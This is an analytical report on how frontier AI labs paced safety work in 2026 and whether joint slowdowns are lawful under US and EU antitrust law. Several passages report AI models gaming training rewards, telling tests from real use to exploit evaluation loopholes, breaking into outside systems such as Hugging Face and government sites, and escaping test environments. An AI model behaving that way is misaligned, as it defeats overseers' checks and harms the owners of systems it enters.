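The few other published facts are hard to interpret. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full rounds of safety tests from three months to six. It explained in the policy's changelog that it wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality work, after its latest tests had finished three days late. This would look like a cut in safety work if one only counted test rounds, but each round may have become more thorough. In April 2025 OpenAI said it was building more automated tests because it now improved its models more often (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*,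 2025). It also kept slower "deep dives" by experts. Automation can save time without lowering quality, but it can also let a lab keep to a schedule that leaves experts too little time.

Even if testing time had stayed constant, testing would now be less effective. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers can miss dangerous abilities.

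Figures for compute and staff became available only in 2026, when labs described their responses to a series of incidents. In August OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring uses compute equal to about 20% of the inference compute it monitors. *Will Anthropic slow down?* (Heath, 2026) calls this a substantial "compute tax" but notes that it is not 20% of all the company's internal inference. If monitoring covered 40% of that inference, it would add 8% to the total, and less as a share of all compute, since training also uses a great deal.

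Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work from April, and some researchers to safeguards and security. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old jobs by early summer. The figure of 150 covers more than safety work, and Anthropic did not say what share of its engineers it represents. Neither company's figures show its annual safety spending, and the two sets of figures cannot be compared.

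### Pauses and restrictions in 2026

Labs held back often enough in 2026 to show that competition does not always force them to hurry. OpenAI described its first pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and Condon (2026) reported its second in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. Anthropic described several measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) covers a Chinese lab's decision to remove material from its training data.

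| 2026 | Lab | What it held back | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Discarded three days of training on one model | The model was learning to game its rewards |
| April | Anthropic | Froze changes to its training environments for about a month | It was producing new environments faster than it could check them |
| July to August | OpenAI | Paused some training for two weeks and its largest planned run for longer | Its models had broken into Hugging Face, and a new model might be dangerously good at hacking |
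| August | Anthropic | Paused higher-risk training for several weeks | Its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems |
| September | OpenAI | Paused training of its latest models | Its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites |
| October | Moonshot | Removed cyberattack material from training data | To limit misuse |

The training was mostly reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI said its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figures.

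Anthropic paused six months after dropping its promise to pause, so a lab can do more than its framework requires. OpenAI's framework may have influenced its conduct more directly. It requires safeguards during development, not just before release, for any model with "critical" abilities, and in August OpenAI concluded that its new model, Astra, might have them.

The pauses also had causes largely unrelated to long-term risk. Most followed an incident that had become public or soon would, and some of the victims were companies that could complain or sue. Containing models that escape their test environments also protects the lab's own systems, not only the public. Both labs were reportedly preparing to go public at valuations around a trillion dollars, so they had a lot to lose. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes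 them as competing to look attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers left for a more capable model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told her that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

Anthropic's February and April measures fit this explanation less well because they came before the summer's incidents. But they also improved the product. A model that has learned to cheat on its training tasks will do worse work for customers, and Anthropic found faults, including broken tasks, in more than 10% of the environments it checked.

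OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training at around the same time over the summer, so neither fell far behind the other. By November their newest models were roughly level on an index that combines many benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). The pauses show that a frontier lab can stop part of its training for a few weeks and keep its place, but they are weak evidence of what happens to a lab that slows down alone.

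Labs have also restricted access to finished models. Anthropic limited access to its Mythos models, which can find and exploit unknown software flaws, and released a successor with safeguards, Fable 5, to the public in June. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered Fable 5 suspended on national security grounds, according to the Future of Life Institute. The order makes it harder to treat release dates as a lab's own choice, because a lab that expects the government to intervene has another reason to hold a model back.

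Moonshot's decision is the easiest to put a number on. Removing the cyberattack material lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. An open-weight developer has a particular reason to act during training, because it loses control of the model on release. Moonshot faced strong competition and did it anyway. But the sacrifice was small in commercial terms, since most customers do not buy a model to attack computers, and an 81% score still leaves a capable hacking tool. The model led open-weight models on another index in December, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

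### Do richer firms do more?

A firm with large profits from another business could wait longer before releasing a model, and would have more to lose from a disaster. The Future of Life Institute's index offers a rough check of this. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. The highest possible score is 4.3.

| Company | Score | Grade | Money from outside AI models | Returned the institute's survey |
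|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Little | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Little | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Google's advertising and cloud | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Advertising | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | Little | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | Online shopping and cloud | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | SpaceX's rockets and satellites | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | Its founder's hedge fund | No |
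| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Little | No |

Google, Meta and Alibaba, the three long-established technology companies, average 1.40, and the other six average 1.21. This difference means very little, because three companies picked at random from the nine would have more than a one-in-three chance of averaging 1.40 or higher. The difference also reverses if xAI and DeepSeek are grouped with the first three as firms with other sources of money. That group then averages 1.06, and the four firms that depend on AI average 1.54.

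The scores do not measure spending, either. They cover practices, disclosures and policies, so a company that does careful work in private can get a low grade. The five companies that returned the survey took the top five places. They may be more careful, or the reviewers may have had more to credit them for.

The top three scores in the table belong to labs with some of the most capable models, which may suggest that firms at the frontier do more for safety. A leading position might help fund safety work, as the charter value argument about banks would suggest. Stronger models might also need more safeguards, or careful labs might attract better researchers and so build better models. xAI doesn't fit easily with any of these explanations, because it may be one of the top firms, yet it received a failing score.

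Law alone doesn't explain the ranking. Anthropic and xAI are both American and are at opposite ends of the table, and Mistral came last although the EU has some of the strictest AI rules. The reviewers did attribute much of the Chinese companies' scores to Chinese regulation. Leadership and culture probably matter a great deal, but nine companies are too few to separate their effects from that of market position. Even five yes-or-no differences, such as whether a company has other profits, leads the market, publishes its weights, sells mainly to businesses and has founders who worry about catastrophe, would give 32 possible combinations, and nine companies could fill at most nine of them.

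Following the same company over time removes some of these differences, since its founders and culture change slowly. Between the winter and summer editions of the index, OpenAI fell from C+ to C, xAI fell from D to F, and Meta rose from D to D+. But laws changed along with competition. GovAI notes that the labs' voluntary frameworks became a basis for legislation in California, New York and the EU, and in May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document explaining how it meets its new legal duties. A lab might therefore improve its published policies to meet a legal deadline while spending less on work that no law requires.

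### Measuring the effect of an antitrust finding

Researchers have not measured how an antitrust finding changes a lab's safety spending, partly because there are so few relevant cases. Judge Mehta's 2025 order against Google is the closest because it covers the Gemini app, but it arose from a finding about search. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* records that the lab published a new version of its safety framework in September 2025, the same month as the order. Comparing the lab's policy before and after the order would therefore find a change that Google had probably been preparing for months.

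The other obstacle is the lack of spending figures. To measure an effect, researchers would need quarterly figures for safety staff, safety compute and testing time, defined the same way before and after the ruling, from both the affected lab and labs that the ruling did not affect. The estimated effect would be the change at the affected lab minus the change at the others, which removes trends that all labs share.

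Even good data might not reveal a modest effect. Suppose safety takes 5% of a lab's compute on average but varies by about one percentage point from quarter to quarter for unrelated reasons. With eight quarters on each side of the ruling, the standard error of the change is √(1/8 + 1/8) = 0.5 points. Subtracting the change at one similar lab raises it to about 0.7 points. A shift of less than about 1.4 points, which is more than a quarter of the lab's safety compute, would be hard to distinguish from chance.

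A second lab is also an imperfect comparison, because an order against one lab affects its rivals. If customers moved from the affected lab to the comparison lab, which then used the new revenue to hire safety staff, the affected lab would appear to have cut back on safety even if it had changed nothing. Labs may also adjust their plans when a lawsuit begins, years before the ruling, so the "before" figures would already include part of the effect.

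A lab releases several models a year, so its internal testing and release records for each model would help researchers more than annual totals. Within the same company and under the same leadership, researchers could compare products that an order affects, such as a consumer chatbot, with products it barely affects, such as models sold to businesses by the token. They would have to account for tests that cover both kinds of product.

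Labs are unlikely to publish such records voluntarily. If OpenAI and Anthropic go public, they will have to disclose total research spending, but accounting rules do not require a separate figure for safety. A competition authority could obtain the records with the kind of power the FTC used in 2024 to study the cloud partnerships. It would first have to decide what counts as safety, because a lab that moved 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy could report all of them or almost none as safety staff.

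## The dispute over agreements between labs to slow down

A lab can pause its own training without breaking antitrust law, because section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements. In 2026, leaders of the main labs began talking publicly about slowing down together, and four of their customers sued within a week of the most prominent proposal.

### From an open letter to a lawsuit

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* on July 28, 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. They did not propose a deal between companies. The signatories included senior staff at several leading labs and wrote of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic,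 OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged the whole industry to cooperate in slowing down in an essay on September 12. He recognised the antitrust problem and wrote that the government would not have to join the labs' discussions but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day.

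Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would welcome a federal framework of safety requirements but saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed the next day that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

*Buist v. Anthropic* followed on September 18 in the federal court for northern California. The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google agreed to improve competing products more slowly, and that subscribers get less for their money as a result. They want triple damages and an injunction on behalf of everyone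 in the country who pays for one of the four services. That class suggests a market for paid chatbot subscriptions, which is narrower than a market for AI models. No ruling in the case had been reported by early December.

The plaintiffs object to the labs restraining one another by private agreement, which they call a "shortcut". The complaint does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs accept that each lab may slow down by itself, and that the labs may ask the government for regulation or an exemption. US law generally protects companies that lobby together, even for rules that would limit competition.

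The case relies on press reports and the executives' public statements, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. It treats Amodei's essay as an offer, the replies as acceptance, and his request for a waiver as proof that he knew the plan was legally risky. That last inference is weak, because a company that asks for permission may simply want to obey the law.

To survive a motion to dismiss, the plaintiffs must allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and similar behaviour by competitors is not enough. Lehane's statement probably helps them most because it confirms private contact. But companies can work together for weeks on test methods without agreeing on how fast to develop anything, and Lehane did not name SpaceXAI. The public statements set no speed, date or penalty. The plaintiffs would also have to show that subscribers lost something, even though OpenAI and Anthropic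 both released stronger flagship models in November.

### Whether the market matters at all

If the court applies the per se rule, the boundaries of the AI market are irrelevant because the plaintiffs would not need to prove the defendants' market power. They would need to prove the agreement and, for damages, their loss. Agreements between competitors to limit output are a classic violation of the rule, and a promise to improve products more slowly resembles one.

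Courts reserve the per se rule for kinds of agreement that they know well from experience. They have little experience of agreements about the pace of AI research, so the defendants have a fair chance of getting the rule of reason instead. That inquiry has three steps:

1. The plaintiffs show that the agreement substantially harms competition, usually by proving that the defendants have power in a relevant market.
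2. The defendants show that it also has benefits for competition.
3. The plaintiffs can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would achieve the same benefits.

The labs' most natural defence belongs in the second step, but the Supreme Court rejected a close relative of it almost fifty years ago.

### When competition itself is the danger

The National Society of Professional Engineers used to forbid its members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The Society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to cut corners, and that badly designed structures would endanger the public. The argument that competition drives AI labs into a race to the bottom on safety follows the same reasoning.

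In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court accepted that competition might lead some suppliers to sell defective products, but still ruled against the Society. It held that the rule of reason does not support a defence "based on the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable". The Court reasoned that Congress had chosen competition, and that only Congress could make an exception for dangerous goods and services.

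Joint testing is the easiest kind of cooperation to reconcile with this ruling, because it doesn't limit what anyone sells. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Felstead (2026) notes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the exercise focused on models already available to the public, and suggests that fear of regulators may be the reason. Tests of unreleased models would be more useful but could reveal a lab's abilities and release plans to a competitor. An outside evaluator could reduce that risk by telling each lab only about the faults it needs to fix.

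Antitrust law also leaves some room for shared standards. In the 1978 opinion, the Supreme Court accepted that professional rules might regulate competition in ways that promote it. A common test of how often models give dangerous answers would help buyers compare them, and labs could still compete to do better on it. But companies may also write a standard to exclude a competitor. In 1988 the Court upheld liability against a maker of steel electrical conduit that, with its allies, had packed a standards meeting with new members to vote against plastic conduit. The steel conduit makers had cited fire safety.

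A joint delay is the hardest agreement to defend. If the labs justify it by arguing that rivalry makes each of them release too soon, they are asking the court to find that competition is harmful. They might distinguish the engineers' case by arguing that most victims of an AI disaster would be outsiders, not customers. That distinction is weak, because people who cross a bridge haven't hired the engineer either. The scale of the possible harm is a real difference, but the Court's reasoning did not depend on how dangerous the product was.

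OpenAI's charter promises that if a careful project is close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI could decide on its own to stop competing, but Felstead argues that assisting the other lab would presumably require that lab's consent, and that the arrangement could then be an illegal agreement to restrict output.

An agreement to delay a release would be easier to defend if it served a lawful joint project. Suppose four labs set up a shared test for models that can break into computer systems, and agree that none will release such a model until the test is finished or thirty days have passed. They could argue that the test doesn't work if a model is already in public use, and that the delay is no longer than the test requires. An open-ended promise to develop more slowly would lack this defense because it isn't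 tied to a joint project.

### A dilemma about the market

Even under the rule of reason, it seems that any agreement between the labs to slow down would be either illegal or useless.

1. If the relevant market is frontier models, the four defendants have nearly all of it, so their agreement to slow down is unlawful.
2. If the market also includes Chinese and other open-weight models, the four have too little power for the agreement to be unlawful.
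3. If outsiders have enough strength to deprive the four of market power, they also have enough to keep AI advancing while the four hold back.

It follows that any agreement strong enough to slow AI is unlawful.

The first premise is too strong. Market power is only part of the plaintiffs' case, and the defendants can still offer a justification. *Professional Engineers* rules out the argument that competition is dangerous, but not every argument about safety. Labs might show, for example, that hospitals buy more AI when all suppliers complete a common security test, which is a benefit within the market.

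The second premise also has exceptions. When competitors make an agreement, plaintiffs can rely on direct evidence of harm, and the Supreme Court said in 2018 that a court may not need to define the market precisely in such cases. If all four labs cancelled planned upgrades in the same week and subscribers found nothing better elsewhere, that would be evidence of market power, whatever the labs' combined market share.

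The third premise can be tested with a little arithmetic. Let the outsiders be *G* months behind the leaders and advancing at the old speed. The leaders agree to advance at a fraction *s* of that speed. After *t* months, the best model in the world is behind where it would have been by

delay = the smaller of (1 − *s*)*t* and *G*.

Mozilla put the gap between open-weight and closed models at about four months. If the leaders halve their speed, AI is four months behind schedule after eight months. By then the outsiders have caught up, and the delay stops growing. A complete halt reaches the same limit in four months. The agreement therefore slows AI down, but only by the length of the leaders' lead. The delay could be longer if outsiders partly depend on copying the leaders' methods and outputs, since they would slow down too.

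Four extra months could be valuable to a lab that has fallen behind on testing. Customers willing to use an outsider's model would wait at most four months longer for a given level of capability, which limits their loss. A short, one-time delay seems most likely to avoid the dilemma under the rule of reason, which requires substantial harm for a violation, but the per se rule prohibits short delays as well as long ones.

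The third premise also assumes that the companies competing for customers are the ones that can advance the frontier. A subscriber who wants help with emails may have a dozen good alternatives to the four defendants, all from companies that couldn't build the next frontier model. In a broad market for chatbot subscriptions, the defendants might therefore have little market power, and their agreement could be lawful even if it slowed AI considerably.

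Plaintiffs could respond by defining the market as competition to build the next generation of models, much as the European Commission analysed "innovation spaces" in the Dow and DuPont merger. That market would include only labs capable of reaching the frontier, and the dilemma would return almost in full. But the class in *Buist* consists of subscribers, so the plaintiffs would still have to show that slower research affects what subscribers receive.

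### The European exception

European law has an explicit exception that American law lacks. Article 101(3) permits an agreement that restricts competition if it meets four conditions, all of which the companies must prove:

- it improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress;
- consumers receive a fair share of the benefit;
- the restrictions are indispensable;
- competition survives for a substantial part of the products.

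The Commission has applied the exception to an agreement to stop making a product. In a decision published in 2000, it approved an agreement among companies with over 90% of European washing machine sales to give up their least energy-efficient models. It estimated that the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost of the better machines. Buyers would also recover that cost through lower electricity bills, and the makers still competed on price and other features. A very high market share therefore did not prevent approval, which makes the first premise of the dilemma weaker in Europe than in the United States.

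An agreement to slow AI would have more trouble meeting the requirement that consumers get a fair share of the benefits. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines, companies can count only the part of a benefit to wider society that goes to consumers in the relevant market. Suppose a delay would cost 30 million European subscribers €20 each, or €600 million in total, and would make a €1 trillion disaster less likely by 0.1 percentage points. The expected benefit to all 450 million Europeans is €1 billion, which is more than the cost. But subscribers are only one fifteenth of the population, so their share is about €67 million. To compensate them, the delay would have to reduce the risk by 0.9 percentage points.

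If the market also includes 300 million people who use AI free, and the total cost of the delay stays the same, consumers' share of the benefit rises to about €733 million and the agreement passes. Under either market definition, the result depends on an estimate of how much the delay reduces the risk. No lab could prove that the reduction is 0.1 points rather than 0.05, whereas the washing-machine makers had electricity consumption figures.

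European courts have also let professional bodies restrict competition for some public purposes without meeting these conditions. In 2023, the EU's top court held that this exception does not cover agreements whose object is to restrict competition. A pact whose stated aim is slower development might well be such an agreement.

### When carmakers held back cleaner engines

Two cases about car pollution explain why authorities are wary of competitors who coordinate on technology. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that since 1953 they had agreed not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. The companies had shared their patents without charge and presented this as cooperation in the public interest. The government said the sharing removed each company's reason to get ahead,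 and that the companies had also agreed on when to install devices they could have fitted sooner. They settled that year without admitting the charges. The consent decree forbade them to agree to delay pollution controls and required them to license their patents to others.

The European Commission decided a similar case in July 2021. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had held technical meetings about AdBlue, a liquid that diesel cars inject into the exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides. A car with a larger tank can use more AdBlue and clean its exhaust better. From 2009 to 2014 the companies coordinated the size of the tanks and their assumptions about average consumption, and each knew the others would not clean exhaust beyond what the law required. The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total, while Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the cartel. It was the Commission's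 first cartel decision based solely on limiting technical development.

The labs propose to hold back capabilities that might endanger the public, whereas the carmakers held back a feature that protected it. But authorities cannot always separate dangerous capabilities from protective ones, because a more capable model may also be better at finding software flaws before criminals do. A company that wants to spend less on research can also describe the cut as a safety precaution.

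The 2021 case offers a more practical distinction. The Commission had no objection when the carmakers standardised the filler neck of the AdBlue tank, discussed the liquid's quality or jointly developed software for dosing it. It objected to their deal on tank sizes, which included an understanding that nobody would do better than the minimum. For AI, a common format for reporting incidents resembles the agreement on the filler neck. An understanding that thirty days of testing is enough, and that no lab will advertise a longer test, resembles the deal on tank sizes. A minimum of thirty days that leaves every lab free to do more would be much safer legally, although it could still restrict competition by delaying releases.

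### Officials and critics

In mid-September, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of AI companies that ask for more safety regulation while also seeking permission to agree on limits to development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The two requests are consistent, since a lab that fears a careless rival would welcome either a law or an agreement that restrained that rival. But a lab that merely wanted less competition would welcome them too, and officials have no reliable way to tell the two kinds of lab apart.

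The administration's more serious accusation was that the labs were "moat-digging", meaning that they wanted to protect their business from competitors. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The accusation has some support because this exemption would go much further than the narrow waiver for conversations in Amodei's essay.

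The charge that slowing down protects the leading labs from competition fits some policies better than others. An agreement that restrains only the leaders gives everyone else time to catch up, so it doesn't protect the leaders by itself. Regulation that also binds newcomers might, since a $20 million audit is a small expense for OpenAI but a serious one for a start-up. An antitrust exemption could still harm competition among the leaders, because executives who meet regularly to discuss development plans can easily learn about one another's prices and customers.

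Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, said that competition between AI companies reduces risk but also raised concerns about the need to regulate them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. At about the same time, a senior American official said that enforcers needed to hear more about proposed safety collaborations before judging them. Ribera's view has some support where customers can see a fault and leave, but less where the harm falls on people who aren't customers. That may be why she also raised regulation.

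Hanley and Rao (2026), critics of large technology companies who work for the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, reached a similar conclusion about the exemption. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, a *Washington Monthly* article, they call the request for it "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides better leadership.

Some lawyers who advise companies also think the labs don't need a waiver. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that existing law leaves more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests, through several routes that offer different degrees of protection and oversight. Both articles concern safety work in general, which is much easier to defend than a joint slowdown.

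### The White House accord

On September 29, eleven days after the subscribers filed *Buist*, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord calls for four layers of control over frontier models, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

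- monitoring of a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use;
- an internal team that checks the monitoring;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no legal duties, but Trump called it morally binding. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

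None of the reported terms protects the companies from antitrust suits, nor would a president's approval. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to keep prices high. The companies argued that federal officials had known about the programme, but the Court said that officials' knowledge or tacit approval gave no immunity. The accord could still help the labs indirectly. A judge is less likely to find regular meetings suspicious when the government has publicly encouraged them, and the Justice Department would find it awkward to prosecute companies for holding them.

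The accord's content also carries little antitrust risk. It covers how each company checks its own models and has no terms on how fast any of them should develop. If the meetings moved on to release dates, the companies could not rely on the accord. Nvidia's presence would then be a particular problem, because a supplier that allocates scarce chips could help enforce a slowdown.

The White House could protect such an agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act. The section gives companies a defence to antitrust claims for actions they take under a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored for national defence. The attorney general must first find that an arrangement less harmful to competition could not reasonably achieve the same purpose. The government used this section during the Covid-19 pandemic to let companies coordinate medical supplies. An administration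 that accuses the labs of trying to keep out competitors seems unlikely to use it for a slowdown.

### Ways to make cooperation lawful

Felstead set out the case for reform before the September dispute. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists the kinds of cooperation labs might want, including joint testing, incident reports, shared computing capacity and an agreed pause when a model crosses a danger threshold. Felstead argues that legal uncertainty can deter labs even from projects a court would probably allow. His later article proposes new agency guidance, more use of review letters and two changes to legislation.

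| Route | Who decides | Could it allow a joint delay? | Protection from suits like *Buist* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | FTC and Justice Department | It could say when they would not object | None, though it may persuade a judge |
| Business review letter | Justice Department | Possibly, for a specific plan | None |
| Joint research statute as it stands | Labs, by notifying the agencies | No | Lower damages for research and testing |
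| The same statute with Felstead's amendment | Congress | Yes, if tied to a specific risk and temporary | Lower damages, and no per se rule |
| Full exemption | Congress | Yes, if drafted to do so | Complete, within its terms |
| Rules set by government | Congress and a regulator | Yes, by ordering it | No private agreement to challenge |

Guidance is the quickest route and the most popular with specialists. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts in November how the law should treat competitors who agree to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would be useful. One warned that industries have often written anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids agencies to weigh safety against competition at all, so they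 could not promise much about joint delay in their guidance. Ferguson may be open to guidance, because he dissented when the FTC withdrew its old guidelines in 2024.

The Justice Department can issue a business review letter saying whether it intends to challenge a plan that companies have described to it. Such a letter would suit a defined project, such as a shared test for hacking ability, better than a general slowdown whose details change every few months. One of the Chamber's experts called for prompt answers. Like guidance, a letter doesn't stop customers from suing.

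The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, first passed in 1984, gives some protection against lawsuits by customers. Courts must judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and companies that have notified the agencies pay only actual damages if they lose. If a class of 20 million subscribers each paid $20 a month for a year, and a joint project made the service worth 5% less, they would lose $12 each, or $240 million in all. Without the statute, they could recover triple that, $720 million, and collect all of it from any one of the companies. Since 2004 the act has also covered organisations that develop standards, but not the companies that take part in them.

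The act excludes agreements to restrict output, so it doesn't cover a pause. Felstead would amend it to cover restrictions that are demonstrably linked to reducing a risk, under a transparent, reviewable process with a time limit. A newly discovered dangerous ability might trigger one. This is a sensible middle course because plaintiffs could still challenge a pause that went too far, but a court would have to consider the circumstances before ruling against it. Congress would need to say explicitly that safety counts as a justification. Otherwise, labs would get rule-of-reason review but still lose under *Professional Engineers*.

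Felstead's other legislative proposal follows a 2015 statute that exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats. A similar exemption for information about dangerous AI behaviour would let a lab that discovers a fault warn another lab the same day. It would also help labs hold back without an agreement, since labs in Fudenberg and Koh's model can pace themselves if each can see what the other has built. A complete exemption for slowing down would protect the labs better, but they could misuse it more easily, and almost none of the Chamber's experts wanted one.

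Government rules avoid the problem of agreement because a law that requires every lab to wait lets each one comply without negotiating with competitors. The rules can also bind developers that would never have joined a voluntary pact. One of the Chamber's experts preferred this route to any change in antitrust law, arguing that the major developers had shown that their incentives do not lead them to protect the public.

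In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside labs and let the government block risky training. A lab would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would end up controlling the rules meant for them. That objection is strongest against evaluators whom the labs choose or pay, and weaker against a fixed waiting period that delays the leading lab first.

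An American law would not bind developers abroad, so waiting could still shrink the leading labs' lead over them. A single 90-day wait would shorten a four-month lead by at most three months, and probably by less because other work would continue. Two such waits in quick succession could eliminate the lead over a foreign developer that did not wait.
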